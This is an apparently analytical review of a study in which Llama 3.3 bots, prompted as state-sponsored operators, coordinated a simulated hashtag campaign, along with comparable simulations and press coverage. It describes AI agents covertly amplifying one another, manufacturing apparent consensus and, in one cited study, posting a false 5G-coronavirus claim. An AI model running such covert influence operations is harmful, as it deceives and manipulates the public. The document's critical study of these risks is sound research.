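Cascade size includes the bots' own re-shares and replies, so a team that mainly promotes itself will produce larger cascades even if no users respond. Without the original post, cascades in the three conditions averaged 2.74, 3.22 and 3.37 responses. Users' re-shares and replies came to 1.08, 1.36 and 1.52 per post, or roughly two fifths of the total, which suggests that the bots supplied most of the rest. Between Common Goal and Collective Decision-Making, however, cascades grew by 0.63 posts and users'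 responses by 0.44, so users seem to account for more than half of the increase.

The depth figures suggest that roughly half of the operators' posts received no response, even from teammates, though the researchers don't discuss this. A post with no response has a depth of 0, and any post with a response has a depth of at least 1, so an average of 0.51 means that at most 51% of the posts received a response. The limits for the other two conditions are 58% and 53%. Under Common Goal, the posts that did get a response averaged at least five each. The large cascades illustrated in the paper are the biggest from each condition.

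Orlando and colleagues also tested whether the bots' audience became more varied. They gave each bot a diversity score, equal to 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of interactions it received from each simulated user. The Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality, is 0 here if all users interact with the bot equally often and close to 1 if one user provides nearly all the interactions. If the calculation covers all forty users, a bot that received the same number of interactions from each of the twenty aligned users and none from the opposed users would score 0.5.

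The bots scored 0.624, 0.616 and 0.613, with no significant differences. Planning and teammate lists did not significantly broaden the audience, although the researchers had predicted they would. The score doesn't separate aligned from opposed users, so it can't be used to tell whether the additional re-shares came from users who already agreed with the campaign.

### Aligned and opposed users

Users' responses differed most clearly by political alignment. Aligned users adopted the hashtag quickly and in greater numbers, regardless of what the bots knew about their teammates. Opposed users took longer, varied more, and saw the hashtag many more times before using it.

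To measure how quickly users adopted the hashtag, the researchers counted the rounds between a user's first interaction with an operator and the user's first use of the hashtag. Among aligned users, the typical gap was close to zero. According to the preprint, this was because users often adopted the hashtag by re-sharing an operator's post, which counts as both an interaction and a use of the hashtag. Some gaps were negative because a user had picked up the hashtag from its feed before interacting with any operator directly.

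Neither this gap nor the number of times users saw the tag before adopting it differed significantly between the three conditions. Yet Orlando and colleagues conclude that better-informed bots increased the "velocity" of the campaign's spread, and the paper's abstract describes adoption as faster. Both could be true if better-informed bots reached users earlier in the run, since the adoption curve would climb sooner even if each user took just as long to respond after first contact. But the claim about speed would then depend entirely on the adoption curves, which the researchers didn't test. Because there were few runs, the lack of a significant difference in the measures they did test is also weak evidence that no difference exists.

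The most widely repeated figure from this part of the study comes from the preprint, in which Orlando and colleagues wrote that over 80% of aligned users had adopted the hashtag after exposure to only ten operator posts. *AI can now run propaganda without human direction*, an account of the study by the software company RaftLabs, gives the figure as 80% after just ten AI-generated posts. The preprint's sentence doesn't appear in the published paper.

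The preprint's 80% figure pools all three conditions, so it cannot show an effect of coordination. It comes from a curve of exposures before first adoption, which normally includes only accounts that adopted. If this one does too, the figure means that 80% of the aligned users who adopted did so within ten exposures, and it doesn't measure how many aligned users never adopted.

The count of exposures is also too low, and the researchers call it a lower bound. It includes operator posts that a user re-shared or answered, and posts that reached the user's feed after the user followed an operator. It leaves out posts in the random half of the feed, which could show a user nearly every new post. If the ten bots each posted in about half of the rounds, a user might see ten of their posts in two rounds without the count rising. The phrase "after seeing just ten posts" therefore misdescribes what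 happened in the simulation, and it would be an even worse guide to how real people respond.

### The larger simulation

Orlando and colleagues report most of the same measures for the simulation with 500 accounts, 100 of them operators, giving one figure per condition without standard deviations.

| 500 accounts | Common Goal | Teammate Awareness | Collective Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
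| Clustering coefficient | 0.064 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| Reciprocity | 0.043 | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Text similarity | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.898 |
| Positivity of replies within the team | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| Co-retweet similarity | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Cascade size | 2.22 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| Cascade depth | 0.683 | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| Cascade breadth | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.62 |

The densities are tiny because the accounts had many more possible links and far fewer chances to make them. Each operator had 99 teammates, and an account with a 4% chance of acting in each of 300 rounds had about twelve turns. Density still rose by more than half when the bots learned their teammates' names, a much larger relative increase than in the main simulation, where the network was already close to full.

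Ballon describes the results at this scale as consistent with the smaller simulation. That is fair for the network measures, co-retweet similarity and cascade size, but the friendlier tone among teammates almost disappeared. Positivity rose by only 0.01, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 in the main simulation. Cascades were smaller even though the audience was ten times as large, presumably because so few accounts were active in any round.

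The researchers give no figures for the simulated users' own network, so the claim that operators interacted more densely than ordinary users is supported only at the smaller scale. The campaign's main objective was to spread a hashtag, but the researchers report nothing about it, so whether it spread through a population of 400 users is unknown.

### Names alone compared with planning together

The claim that names alone worked nearly as well as planning holds up on some measures and not on others.

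Giving the bots their teammates' names was enough to raise the share of re-shares within the team and the density of the network to about the level reached with planning. In the larger simulation, where the network had plenty of room to become denser, names accounted for 0.016 of the 0.020 increase in density. They also accounted for about three quarters of the increase in cascade size in the main simulation and about nine tenths in the larger one.

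Co-retweet similarity is evidence against the claim. It rose by 0.03 in the main simulation when the bots learned one another's names, and by another 0.05 when they also planned. The increases in the larger simulation were 0.04 and 0.08. Learning names therefore accounts for only about a third of the total gain in each simulation, and Orlando and colleagues report a significant difference between Teammate Awareness and Collective Decision-Making on this measure. Replies within the team also rose further with planning, from 64% to 73%. The preprint had put the two conditions at 63% and 65%, so the additional runs weakened the case that they were nearly equal on this measure.

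The effect on text similarity was inconsistent between the two simulations. In the main simulation, similarity rose by 0.05, and giving the bots their teammates' names accounted for 0.01 of that increase. In the larger simulation, the bots that had only the names wrote more alike than the bots that planned.

A list of names was enough to make the bots concentrate on their own team, and planning made them more likely to re-share the same posts. That overlap could be a drawback in a real campaign, because investigators use it to find accounts that are working together.

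## Whether the bots organised themselves and whether they spread falsehoods

The Teammate Awareness bots received an order to work together as well as their teammates' names, so their results don't support the claim that names alone worked nearly as well as planning. The order appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main text.

### What the researchers told the bots

Orlando and colleagues state in the main text that the bots had no "explicit coordination guidelines" and that the three conditions differed only in the information available to the bots.

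The Common Goal prompt begins "You are a state-sponsored operator involved in an orchestrated influence campaign". It then gives the bot's persona and its objective, which is to promote the candidate and amplify the hashtag. The bot can post, reply, re-share or stay silent. The prompt contains no request to help anyone else, although the word "orchestrated" implies other operators.

The Teammate Awareness prompt repeats all this and adds a reminder that the bot is working closely with other state-sponsored operators. It then gives the instruction "You must actively coordinate your activities with the following users", the names of the other nine bots, and the statement "Coordination is not optional". It ends with advice to keep considering what teammates are doing and "how you can support or build upon it".

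In the appendix, the researchers describe this prompt as the Common Goal prompt extended "with explicit instructions for coordination", which is hard to reconcile with their main text. The most charitable reading is that by "guidelines" they meant specific tactics, such as a rule to re-share every teammate's post within one round. The prompt contains no such rules. Even so, the conditions differed in more than information, because this prompt also ordered the bots to cooperate.

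The order was already in the preprint, where Orlando and colleagues introduce the Teammate Awareness prompt in the appendix with the same phrase about explicit instructions. The preprint's main text also contains the same denial. They went further in the preprint's discussion than in the published one, calling it striking that coordination emerged without the bots "communicating, sharing strategies, or following explicit guidelines". In the published version, they write only that there was no direct communication or central planning. That is an improvement, though the bots did communicate in public, since nearly two thirds of their replies in this condition went to one another. They still claim in the published paper that awareness of teammates' identities "alone" can match or closely approach planning.

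### Names and an order at the same time

Teammate Awareness therefore differs from Common Goal in at least two ways, and either could explain the tighter coordination. Separating their effects would take four conditions, and the USC team ran two of them.

| | No order to coordinate | Order to coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| No teammates' names | Common Goal | Not run |
| Teammates' names | Not run | Teammate Awareness |

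The density of the bots' network rose by 0.15 between Common Goal and Teammate Awareness. Teammate Awareness added both names and an order, and the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from each alone or from their combination. Either one alone could account for the whole rise, or they might have an effect only together.

A bot can hardly support its teammates if it doesn't know who they are, which suggests that the names mattered. But the Common Goal bots could work out who their teammates were from the hashtag. Only operators knew it at the start, so any account that used it in the first round had to be an operator. If the bots could already recognise one another, the list added little and the order probably had most of the effect.

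The comparison between Teammate Awareness and Collective Decision-Making avoids this problem, because the bots had a list of teammates and an order to cooperate in both. The finding that planning sessions added little for these bots on several measures therefore still holds.

The researchers' advice to platforms is less well supported. They suggest that platform features that reveal or signal alignment between accounts may be enough to trigger highly organised collective behaviour, and The Washington Times (2026) repeated this as a significant implication of the study. Such a feature would show users who shares their cause without giving them an order, and the researchers never tested that condition.

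The confound weakens the scientific claim that this coordination arose by itself, but it matters much less to anyone worried about misuse. A propagandist who can give bots a list of names can also tell them to coordinate. The researchers did not disguise the task, and Llama 3.3 still carried it out. Whichever part of the prompt was responsible, one short paragraph was enough to get ten bots to concentrate on promoting one another.

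The bots that gave reasons for re-sharing teammates' posts had been instructed to consider what their teammates were doing and to support it. A bot that gave this as its reason may just have been repeating its prompt. In the preprint, however, Orlando and colleagues wrote that the bots tended to imitate their teammates "spontaneously".

The researchers examined the bots' reasons only in the two conditions that included the instruction. Logs from the Common Goal condition, which lacked the instruction, would be more informative. If a bot there wrote that another account seemed to be working for the same campaign and deserved a boost, it would have identified an ally and decided to help without anyone suggesting it.

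### The prompt for the planning sessions

The five strategies that the bots proposed under Collective Decision-Making have a similar problem. Before each set of proposals, the software prompted the bots to think about how to coordinate and to focus on "message consistency, audience engagement, and collaborative campaign strategies".

Four of the five strategies nearly restate that sentence. Consistent messaging and shared key phrases are both forms of message consistency. Engaging receptive people outside the team is audience engagement, and promoting one another's posts is collaboration. The other strategy, boosting posts that were already doing well, has no direct counterpart there, but the bots had just received a summary of which posts were doing well.

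Some of the more specific proposals are better evidence that the bots came up with ideas themselves. Nothing in the prompt suggests pairing a bot that posts often with one that has an engaging style, or having each bot emphasise a different aspect of the message. If the researchers had asked only how to increase the campaign's impact, and the bots had still arrived at the same five strategies, the resemblance to real operations would be stronger evidence of this.

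Press accounts left out the researchers' prompts, which contained instructions relevant to some of the bots' tactics. The Washington Times reported that the bots "independently converged" on the five strategies. RaftLabs went further, writing that "every tactic emerged without a single line of instruction", and listed synchronised posting, hashtag flooding, unified messaging and strategic audience targeting. Every operator's prompt included an order to amplify the hashtag, and the planning prompt covered consistent messages and audience engagement. The study did not measure whether the bots posted at the same time.

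### The case for self-organisation

The researchers still have a good defence, because an order to coordinate leaves bots to decide nearly everything about how to do it. These bots could have divided the audience among themselves, taken turns posting, argued in public to attract attention, or just praised one another. They turned a general order into hundreds of actions that suited it, without the rule for each behaviour that scripted bots need.

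The study's best evidence for self-organisation comes from the Common Goal condition. The bots there were not given their teammates' names or told to cooperate, yet they sent more than four fifths of their re-shares to one another and formed a much denser network than the simulated users did. The order to cooperate in the Teammate Awareness prompt cannot explain this result. However, the researchers treat Common Goal mainly as a baseline for the other two conditions.

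But this clustering could arise even if no bot took the others into account. Each bot's task was to amplify a hashtag, and re-sharing posts that contain it is an obvious way to do that. At the start, only operators' posts contained it, so ten bots working independently would have begun by re-sharing one another's posts.

A rough calculation suggests that the hashtag alone cannot explain how often the bots picked teammates' posts. Under Common Goal, 42% of original posts contained the hashtag. If all accounts posted equally often and the bots used it every time, they wrote 20 of every 42 posts with the hashtag. A bot choosing at random among other accounts' posts with the hashtag would then have picked a teammate about 45% of the time, but the bots did so 83% of the time. The early rounds, when few users had adopted the hashtag, would explain some of the gap. The content of the posts may explain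 more, since the bots reliably praised the candidate and a simulated user might have used the hashtag to complain.

A decoy account would help to settle this. The researchers could add a simulated supporter who isn't one of the operators but praises the candidate and uses the hashtag as often as they do. If Common Goal bots re-shared the decoy's posts as readily as their teammates' posts, they would be selecting posts that suited their task. If they favoured their teammates' posts, they would have somehow identified their teammates, which would be much stronger evidence of coordination.

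### The missing comparison group

The simulated users are a poor control group for the bots. Their prompt describes them as social media users discussing a topic, who may post, reply, re-share or stay silent. They have no common objective and nothing to promote, and half of them disagree with the other half about politics, so a difference between them and the bots is to be expected.

Orlando and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bots' re-sharing patterns are "unique to coordinated operational behavior", but their comparison doesn't show that the patterns are unique. Any group with a shared enthusiasm, such as the fans of a band, could equally behave this way. The researchers could make a slightly fairer comparison with their existing data by calculating the same measures for the twenty aligned users alone, who at least have similar politics.

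A proper control would use ten bots prompted to act as ordinary supporters who like the candidate and hope the hashtag catches on, with no mention of a state sponsor, an operation or a team. If these bots re-shared one another about as much as the Common Goal bots did, shared enthusiasm would explain most of the clustering in the Common Goal condition. If they clustered much less, something about the operator role would have contributed to that clustering.

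The bots' tactics may have come from the prompt's description of the job. Llama 3.3 presumably learned from many texts about influence operations, including news reports and research on how they use hashtags and re-share rings. A prompt that begins with "state-sponsored operator" may lead the model to use the tactics it associates with that role. The bots would then be reproducing known tactics, which is useful to a propagandist but is not evidence that they discovered those tactics by interacting. Prompting them as ordinary supporters instead would remove the cue.

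Testing names without the order, the order without names, and the ordinary supporters would add three conditions. With ten runs of each, they would take about as much computing time as the three main conditions did, roughly two months on one of the researchers' machines. That is a lot of computing time for an academic group, but not a prohibitive amount.

### What "emergent" means here

Coordination is emergent only if the agents adjust their behaviour to one another and nobody has ordered them to do so.

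Under Common Goal, nobody ordered the bots to help one another, but there is little evidence that they adjusted to one another rather than pursuing the same task side by side. Under Teammate Awareness, the bots' stated reasons suggest that they paid attention to their teammates, but they had orders to do so. The same applies to Collective Decision-Making, which used the same prompt and added a planning procedure. So no condition provides strong evidence that the bots adjusted to one another without orders to do so.

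The word "emergent" better fits the details of how the bots coordinated. When bots copy one another's re-shares, some posts spread within the team and others don't, without anyone choosing which. That process fits the usual meaning of emergence even if an order to cooperate started it. "Emergent tactics under an order to coordinate" would be a fair description of the Teammate Awareness result.

### What humans did and did not do

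The campaign ran without humans only once a run had begun. Before that, the researchers set the aim, picked the team and supplied the personas and prompts. During the run, nobody chose a post or a target, or approved a plan.

The bots also had less freedom than the word "autonomous" may suggest. They mainly controlled how they worded their posts and where they directed their attention. They could not change the campaign's aim, open new accounts, recruit new members or drop a teammate that performed badly. Even the choice between posting and re-sharing in a given round may have been random.

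Collective Decision-Making gave the bots more say over strategy, but it also involved the most human design, since humans drew up the planning procedure and the bots filled in its content. It would have been more impressive if the Teammate Awareness bots had started holding something like a planning session of their own through public replies, but the published excerpts show no sign of this.

Ballon's USC announcement describes human involvement inconsistently. It opens with a scenario in which AI agents spread a manufactured consensus "without a single human being in the loop". It later says that a hostile government or other bad actor sets the goal and designates the team, and concludes that the machinery can run "with limited human guidance". The later description is accurate. The Washington Times handled this point better than the university, reporting that a human must still set the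 goal and assemble the team, and that the study does not suggest AI launches influence operations on its own.

Both accounts are misleading about the order to coordinate. Ballon mentions only the teammates' names when explaining why the Teammate Awareness bots coordinated almost as well as those that planned, as does the paper's abstract. The Washington Times, in an article it says was produced with AI assistance, added that the bots did this without "receiving explicit instructions to do so", which the appendix contradicts. The mistake probably originated with the researchers, since the wording is very close to the preprint's sentence about sharing strategies and following explicit guidelines. Nothing in the abstract or the discussion would have given a journalist reason to doubt it.

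Ballon also writes that such networks could push disinformation "at a speed and scale no human team could match". This is a forecast, as the study included no human team. The simulation took a little over a minute per account in each round on the researchers' hardware, and a practised person could perhaps keep up with that for a while. The bots would outpace a person on faster hardware, but the experiment did not test this.

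### Whether the bots spread falsehoods

The image caption on one copy of the USC announcement reads "Swarms of AI agents can now coordinate to spread disinformation at scale". Elsewhere in the announcement, Ballon refers to "false narratives" and "the machinery of disinformation". The Washington Times called the simulated campaigns disinformation in its opening sentence. Orlando and colleagues do not use the word "disinformation" in the body of the published paper. They write about information operations and say they studied how the bots coordinated rather than the political content of the campaign.

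Nobody checked whether the bots' posts were true. The operators' prompts contain no instruction either to lie or to be truthful. They describe the hashtag as emphasising a key policy priority and include an instruction for each bot to write posts that reflect its opinions, background and campaign objectives. A bot could do this by posting only opinions, such as "this candidate has the right priorities", which a fact-checker could not mark as false.

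The simulation involved another kind of deception, since each operator posted under an individual user's profile while working for a state-sponsored campaign. But the prompts include no instruction to hide the sponsor, and the researchers don't report whether any of the bots revealed it.

Some of the posts may well have contained falsehoods. Language models often make up details, and a bot praising a candidate might invent an achievement or misstate an opponent's position. If the candidate was fictitious, as Ballon reports, any specific claim about the candidate's record was invented, and only claims about real people, policies and events could be checked for accuracy. The study therefore provides no evidence that the bots kept to the truth either.

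A study of disinformation would need a different design. The researchers could give one team of bots a false claim to spread and another team a true claim of similar interest, then count how many simulated users repeated each. They would also need to record how often the model refused, because promoting a candidate is an ordinary political activity, and a model that does it might still refuse to make a claim that contradicts its training. The USC results don't show whether Llama 3.3 would have refused.

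The study also did not measure belief. Orlando and colleagues never asked a simulated user what it thought of the candidate. They call hashtag use, re-shares, replies and cascades "impact metrics" and "influence outcomes", terms that a reader could easily take to mean persuasion.

The software could easily have paused every ten rounds and asked each simulated user to rate the candidate privately from 0 to 10, without adding the answer to the user's memory. However, the design left little room for opinions to change. Each user's political profile stayed the same throughout the run, and the software included it in every prompt. Only the record of recent activity could have carried a change of mind from one round to the next. If an opposed user had come to like the candidate, its prompts would still have described it as an opponent.

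Luceri's statement that disinformation campaigns "could soon be fully automated" is a reasonable prediction, because bots that can promote a hashtag can probably promote a false claim if the model will write it. Ye's comment in the same announcement is closer to the experiment. She says that coordinated agents can manufacture the appearance of consensus, manipulate trending dynamics and spread a message faster, none of which requires a false statement. The study has some evidence on consensus, since ten accounts posted very similar praise, and weaker evidence on speed. It has none on trending, because the researchers don't describe a trending list on their platform.

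## What other simulations show and how far simulated users resemble people

The USC study left open whether AI agents would work together without being told to. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of its design with a different model, but three other groups have simulated teams or crowds of AI agents, with different amounts of coordination built in. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) told their agents that they belonged to a malicious group spreading false claims. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) put a manager agent in charge of the operators. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) rewarded agents for agreeing with one partner at a time and never mentioned a larger group.

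| | Ren and colleagues | Olejnik and colleagues | Ashery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 900 simulated users, 100 operators | 10,000 simulated users, 1,000 operators | 24 players |
| Main model | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 4 31B | Four models, tested separately |
| Runs | 10 per set-up | 13 with operators and 13 without, per set-up | 20 to 40 per model |
| Coordination | Ordered | Ordered and managed | Rewarded in pairs, otherwise left open |
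| Main outcome | Users' likes, re-shares and comments | Users' opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 | Whether all players choose the same letter |

### Coordination with and without orders

In their prompt for each operator, Ren and colleagues described it as a member of a malicious group, told it how many partners it had and suggested that it collaborate with "other bad actors". Their software also gave it a progress report on the group's posts and the lessons that other members had drawn from theirs. Orlando and colleagues cite this study among those in which coordination was typically predefined. That description is fair, but it also fits their own Teammate Awareness prompt. Ren and colleagues write that their agents' tactics "emerge without explicit programming", which overstates the result in much the same way as the USC paper does.

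IO Factory leaves even less room for self-organisation. Its manager reads summaries of the campaign and sends private directives to the operators, who go through ten phases from reconnaissance to evaluation. The operators' average score for coordinated posting was a perfect 1.000, with no variation between runs, as one would expect from a team under this much direction.

Of the three, the letter game comes closest to showing agents coordinate without being told to. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. With every model, all 24 agents in the group settled on one letter, and groups of 200 could do so too.

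A simple habit can produce this result. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A slightly more common letter gets more matches, so more agents keep it and it becomes more common still. This counts as emergence in the sense relevant to the USC study, because the agents reached group-wide agreement by adjusting to one another, without being told to reach it. But the points gave each agent a reason to match its partner, an incentive the Common Goal bots did not have. Matching a letter is also much simpler than working out which accounts are allies and deciding to help them.

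Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that results like these are indistinguishable from data leakage, because the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games and their usual outcome. Ashery's team answered in a *Reply to "Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage"* (2025) that contamination is an important challenge for this kind of research but does not explain their main findings. The behaviour of Llama 3.1 agents supports this reply. They at first chose the letters Q and M about equally often, but by their third game they chose M 56% of the time, and groups went on to favour it. A model could have learned from its training data that players of this game converge, but it is hard to see where it would have learned that they prefer M. The USC study cannot be defended in the same way, because every tactic its bots used is familiar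 from published accounts of influence operations.

AI agents also post on live platforms where nobody assigns them a common goal. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) covers about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a network similar to X where every user is an AI agent with a written backstory and a memory. These agents influenced one another and tended to connect with similar agents, much as people do. This supports the explanation that the Common Goal bots clustered because they were alike, not because they acted as a team.

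*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the agent network Moltbook, is more sceptical about agents' social behaviour. The researchers report a gap between what simulations had suggested and what happened on the live platform, where agents had no memory between sessions, no real goals and no social incentives. They point out that simulations supply all three. Anyone running an influence campaign would supply them too, so the gap is a better reason to doubt simulated users than to doubt operator bots.

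### Leaders, plans and the number of accounts

Ren and colleagues compared operators that took tasks from a leader agent with operators that had no leader and watched and imitated one another. The leaderless group got more likes and re-shares from simulated users, and earned more in a second simulation, of fraud on a shopping site. The researchers think a leader makes the members behave alike, so the group tries fewer approaches.

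This agrees with the USC finding that a team of bots doesn't need central planning. The two studies differ on whether planning does harm, since the USC users re-shared the bots' posts slightly more often when the bots had planned together. This may be because the USC bots wrote their own proposals and the orchestrator only counted them, whereas Ren and colleagues' leader gave instructions.

Ren and colleagues also varied the number of operators while holding their total activity constant. A single operator reduced the spread of false posts. Dividing the same activity among more than ten operators increased it, although each additional account eventually added less. The researchers suspect that a single account's activity leads the recommendation system to favour the few posts it likes, at the expense of the others. The USC team always had one operator for every four users, so its results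 can't show how much of the campaign's reach came from numbers rather than coordination.

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison of leaderless and led groups with Llama 3.1 8B and got consistent results for false posts. The USC team had found this model too weak to write campaign posts reliably, but the operators here had an easier job because the software supplied them with false claims from a dataset of fake news, though they could also write their own. In one published example, an agent running on the small Qwen model posted that a new study had linked 5G to the coronavirus. At least one model would therefore spread a false claim on request, which the USC study didn't test.

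A different kind of simulation suggests that operators' links to their audience matter more than their links to one another. *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) models how information spreads through a network taken from real data when someone controls a set of inauthentic accounts. An early version, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (2019), describes this as a minimal model of social media. The researchers built coordination into the model, so the study can't show whether it would arise by itself. In *Stuff*, Menczer, one of the researchers, describes what is probably the same study. He says infiltration, in which inauthentic accounts get members of a community to follow them, was by far the most effective tactic.

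By that standard, the USC bots did poorly, because simulated users followed them slightly less than chance would predict in every condition. The bots may have had little need for followers, since the random half of each feed showed their posts to everyone. Their failure to win followers could have mattered much more on a platform without such a feed.

### Simulated opinions

Unlike the USC team, Olejnik and colleagues measured their simulated users' opinions and paired each campaign run with a run that had the same users but no operators. They then compared how far average opinions moved. One campaign raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three shifts were statistically significant, and the researchers based their tests on whole runs, which avoids the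 main problem with the USC team's tests on pairs of posts.

The simulated users did not change their own minds, however. When a user encountered a post, the language model acted as a judge and rated the post. A formula then changed the user's opinion score by

Δ = p · τ · u · r · λ · d · γ

Here p is the post's persuasiveness, τ is the user's trust in its source, u is how readily that user changes, and r is a weight that shrinks when the user sees the same post again. The direction of the post is d, and the judge's confidence is γ. The researchers set λ, the rate of change for the topic. For example, if p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, γ = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and the other terms equal 1, the score rises by 0.024, and doubling λ would double that change.

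If the weights are positive, a post that the judge considers favourable to the campaign can only move a user towards the campaign or have no effect. The direction of the overall result was therefore close to guaranteed, and its size depends on the settings. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

Their more useful finding is that changes in users' opinions did not match changes in what they posted. Trust in Russia and support for eating insects rose by the same amount, but by the end about 3% of users' posts discussed Russia and only 1% discussed eating insects. In the campaign against public institutions, which had the largest effect on opinion, users hardly ever re-shared posts. So even in a simulation, re-shares and hashtag use are poor measures of opinion.

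In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) measured simulated users' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. They turned a few users into manipulators by setting their opinions to one extreme or the other and making them more active and more stubborn. They report that even a few manipulators increased polarisation considerably. The manipulators had no team and pushed in both directions, so the experiment tests how an audience responds to extreme voices, not whether bots coordinate.

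Part of the increase is also automatic, because the researchers define polarisation as the variance of all users' opinions, including the manipulators'. Suppose 100 users all start at 0 and the researchers move five to 1 and five to −1. Polarisation rises from 0 to 0.1 before anyone has read a post. Calculating the variance for the other 90 users alone would show how much the manipulators influenced them.

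### Simulated users in place of people

The evidence that language models behave like human users consists mostly of broad resemblances. On Törnberg and Larooij's all-bot platform, a tiny minority of posts received most of the attention. According to Tangermann, Törnberg explains that toxic content affects who connects with whom, and those connections then determine what people see. Real platforms also have unequal attention and hostile camps, so the simulation reproduces some of their features, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. In a later experiment with personas, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos found that a few partisan sentences in the profiles could account for most of the division between camps. A simulation in which the profiles cause the division could easily mislead researchers about how to reduce it.

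*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) compares models with people in more detail. People in conversation pick up each other's style, and those with less status tend to adapt more. The researchers simulated conversations between unequal pairs, such as a school principal and a teacher, and counted how many of eight style markers showed adaptation. Most models adapted strongly in both roles, while OpenAI's GPT models did so on about four markers. Status made less difference than it does among people. If this carries over to social media, a simulated user might imitate an unknown account almost as readily as a prominent one, which would make a campaign run by ten unknown accounts look more effective than it would be with real people.

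Simulated users may also be too agreeable. Developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant, and a persona may not fully override that training. In the USC study, simulated users' replies averaged 0.64 or 0.65 for positivity in every condition, which seems high for a group evenly split over an election. Orlando and colleagues don't say how positive real replies are. To check whether the simulated users are too friendly, they could run the same classifier on replies by the real Twitter users behind the personas, whose posts are in the same dataset.

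Simulated users may be harder than people to persuade of false claims. *Unmasking Conversational Bias in AI Multiagent Systems* cites earlier findings that AI agents tend to reject such claims, often because of safety filters. Simulated users may also adopt slogans more readily than people do, so a researcher could not correct both errors by scaling the results down.

The lack of variety is a separate problem. The forty simulated users in the USC study had different personas but shared one model, so any odd habit of Llama 3.3 could affect all of them. Statisticians account for such similarity with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of users and ρ is the correlation between their responses. If ρ is 0.2, forty users provide about as much information as four or five independent ones. Repeating the simulation ten times doesn't solve this, because every run uses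 the same model.

Ashery and colleagues found that results can vary greatly between models. After a group of agents had settled on a letter, they added agents that always used a different one and recorded how many it took to convert the rest. Depending on the model and the letter, it took between 2% and 67% of the group. Similar experiments with people support a threshold of about 25%. The USC operators made up 20% of their platform, which would be more than enough in some of these groups and far too few in others. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the range is a good reason to distrust any adoption rate from a single model. Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as substitutes for people.

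The most direct reason to doubt the USC study's hashtag results is that the simulated users may have copied the hashtag from posts in their prompts. Language models are trained to continue text in a way that fits what came before. Each simulated user's prompt could contain up to 100 posts, and if many of them end with the same hashtag, the model may add it too, whatever the persona thinks of the candidate. Copying can't fully explain the results, because users opposed to the candidate also saw the bots' posts and adopted the hashtag more slowly. It could still account for much of the hashtag's overall use. To measure copying, the researchers could have ten ordinary accounts add a meaningless hashtag to their posts as often as the bots use theirs. Users would have no political reason to adopt it, so its spread would give a baseline for copying.

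### When comparisons between conditions still hold

Orlando and colleagues ask readers to use their results only to compare conditions, because an error common to all conditions cancels out in a comparison. If simulated users are 30 percentage points too likely to adopt a hashtag, true rates of 10% and 15% will appear as 40% and 45%. Both figures are wrong, but the five-point difference between them is right. Olejnik and colleagues rely on the same logic when they subtract the change in a run without operators.

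The error cancels only if it is the same size in every condition. Suppose each exposure to a hashtag gives a person a 1% chance of adopting it and a simulated user a 10% chance, and that a better-organised campaign doubles the number of exposures.

| Exposures | People who adopt | Simulated users who adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

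Going from 10 exposures to 20 adds about 9 percentage points among people and 23 among simulated users, so the simulation exaggerates the benefit of better organisation. Going from 50 to 100 adds 24 points among people but almost nothing among simulated users, so the simulation hides the benefit. The better-organised campaign still does better in each case, but the size of its simulated advantage is meaningless. Users in the USC simulation could see nearly every new post, so it could well have hidden the benefit of better organisation.

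A simulation can even rank the conditions in the wrong order if people react to something that simulated users ignore. The USC bots' posts were most alike under Collective Decision-Making. A person who noticed several accounts praising a candidate in nearly the same words might become suspicious and avoid the hashtag, while a simulated user that mainly copies what it sees would become more likely to use it. In that case, collective planning would help the campaign in the simulation but hurt it on X.

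This argument does not apply to the clearest result about the audience, that aligned users adopted the hashtag sooner than opposed users. That result compares two kinds of persona within the same condition. If Llama 3.3 exaggerates how partisans behave, the exaggeration is part of the measured difference, and comparing conditions would not remove it.

The findings about the operator bots are more reliable. These bots are AI agents standing in for AI agents, so comparing how they behave with and without their teammates' names requires no assumption about human psychology. It does require assuming that other models would behave the same way, which only a rerun can test. The planning condition also depends somewhat on the simulated users, because the bots based their plans on how those users had responded to earlier posts. They might have planned differently for a public that was harder to please.

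## What experiments on people show about AI persuasion

Experiments on people are better evidence of what a team of bots could achieve than experiments on simulated users, but most don't test hashtag campaigns. In the experiments with the largest effects, a person spends several minutes discussing one issue with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. Researchers have also tested chatbots that slip short arguments into conversations about other things. In a hashtag campaign, people come across short posts from many accounts that seem unconnected, and they can scroll past all of them.

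| | Open conversation | Covert nudging | Hashtag campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the topic | The researcher | Usually the user | The campaign |
| What the person reads | Several detailed replies | A few sentences at a time | Short posts, often repeated |
| Answers to the person's own objections | Yes | Sometimes | Only in replies |
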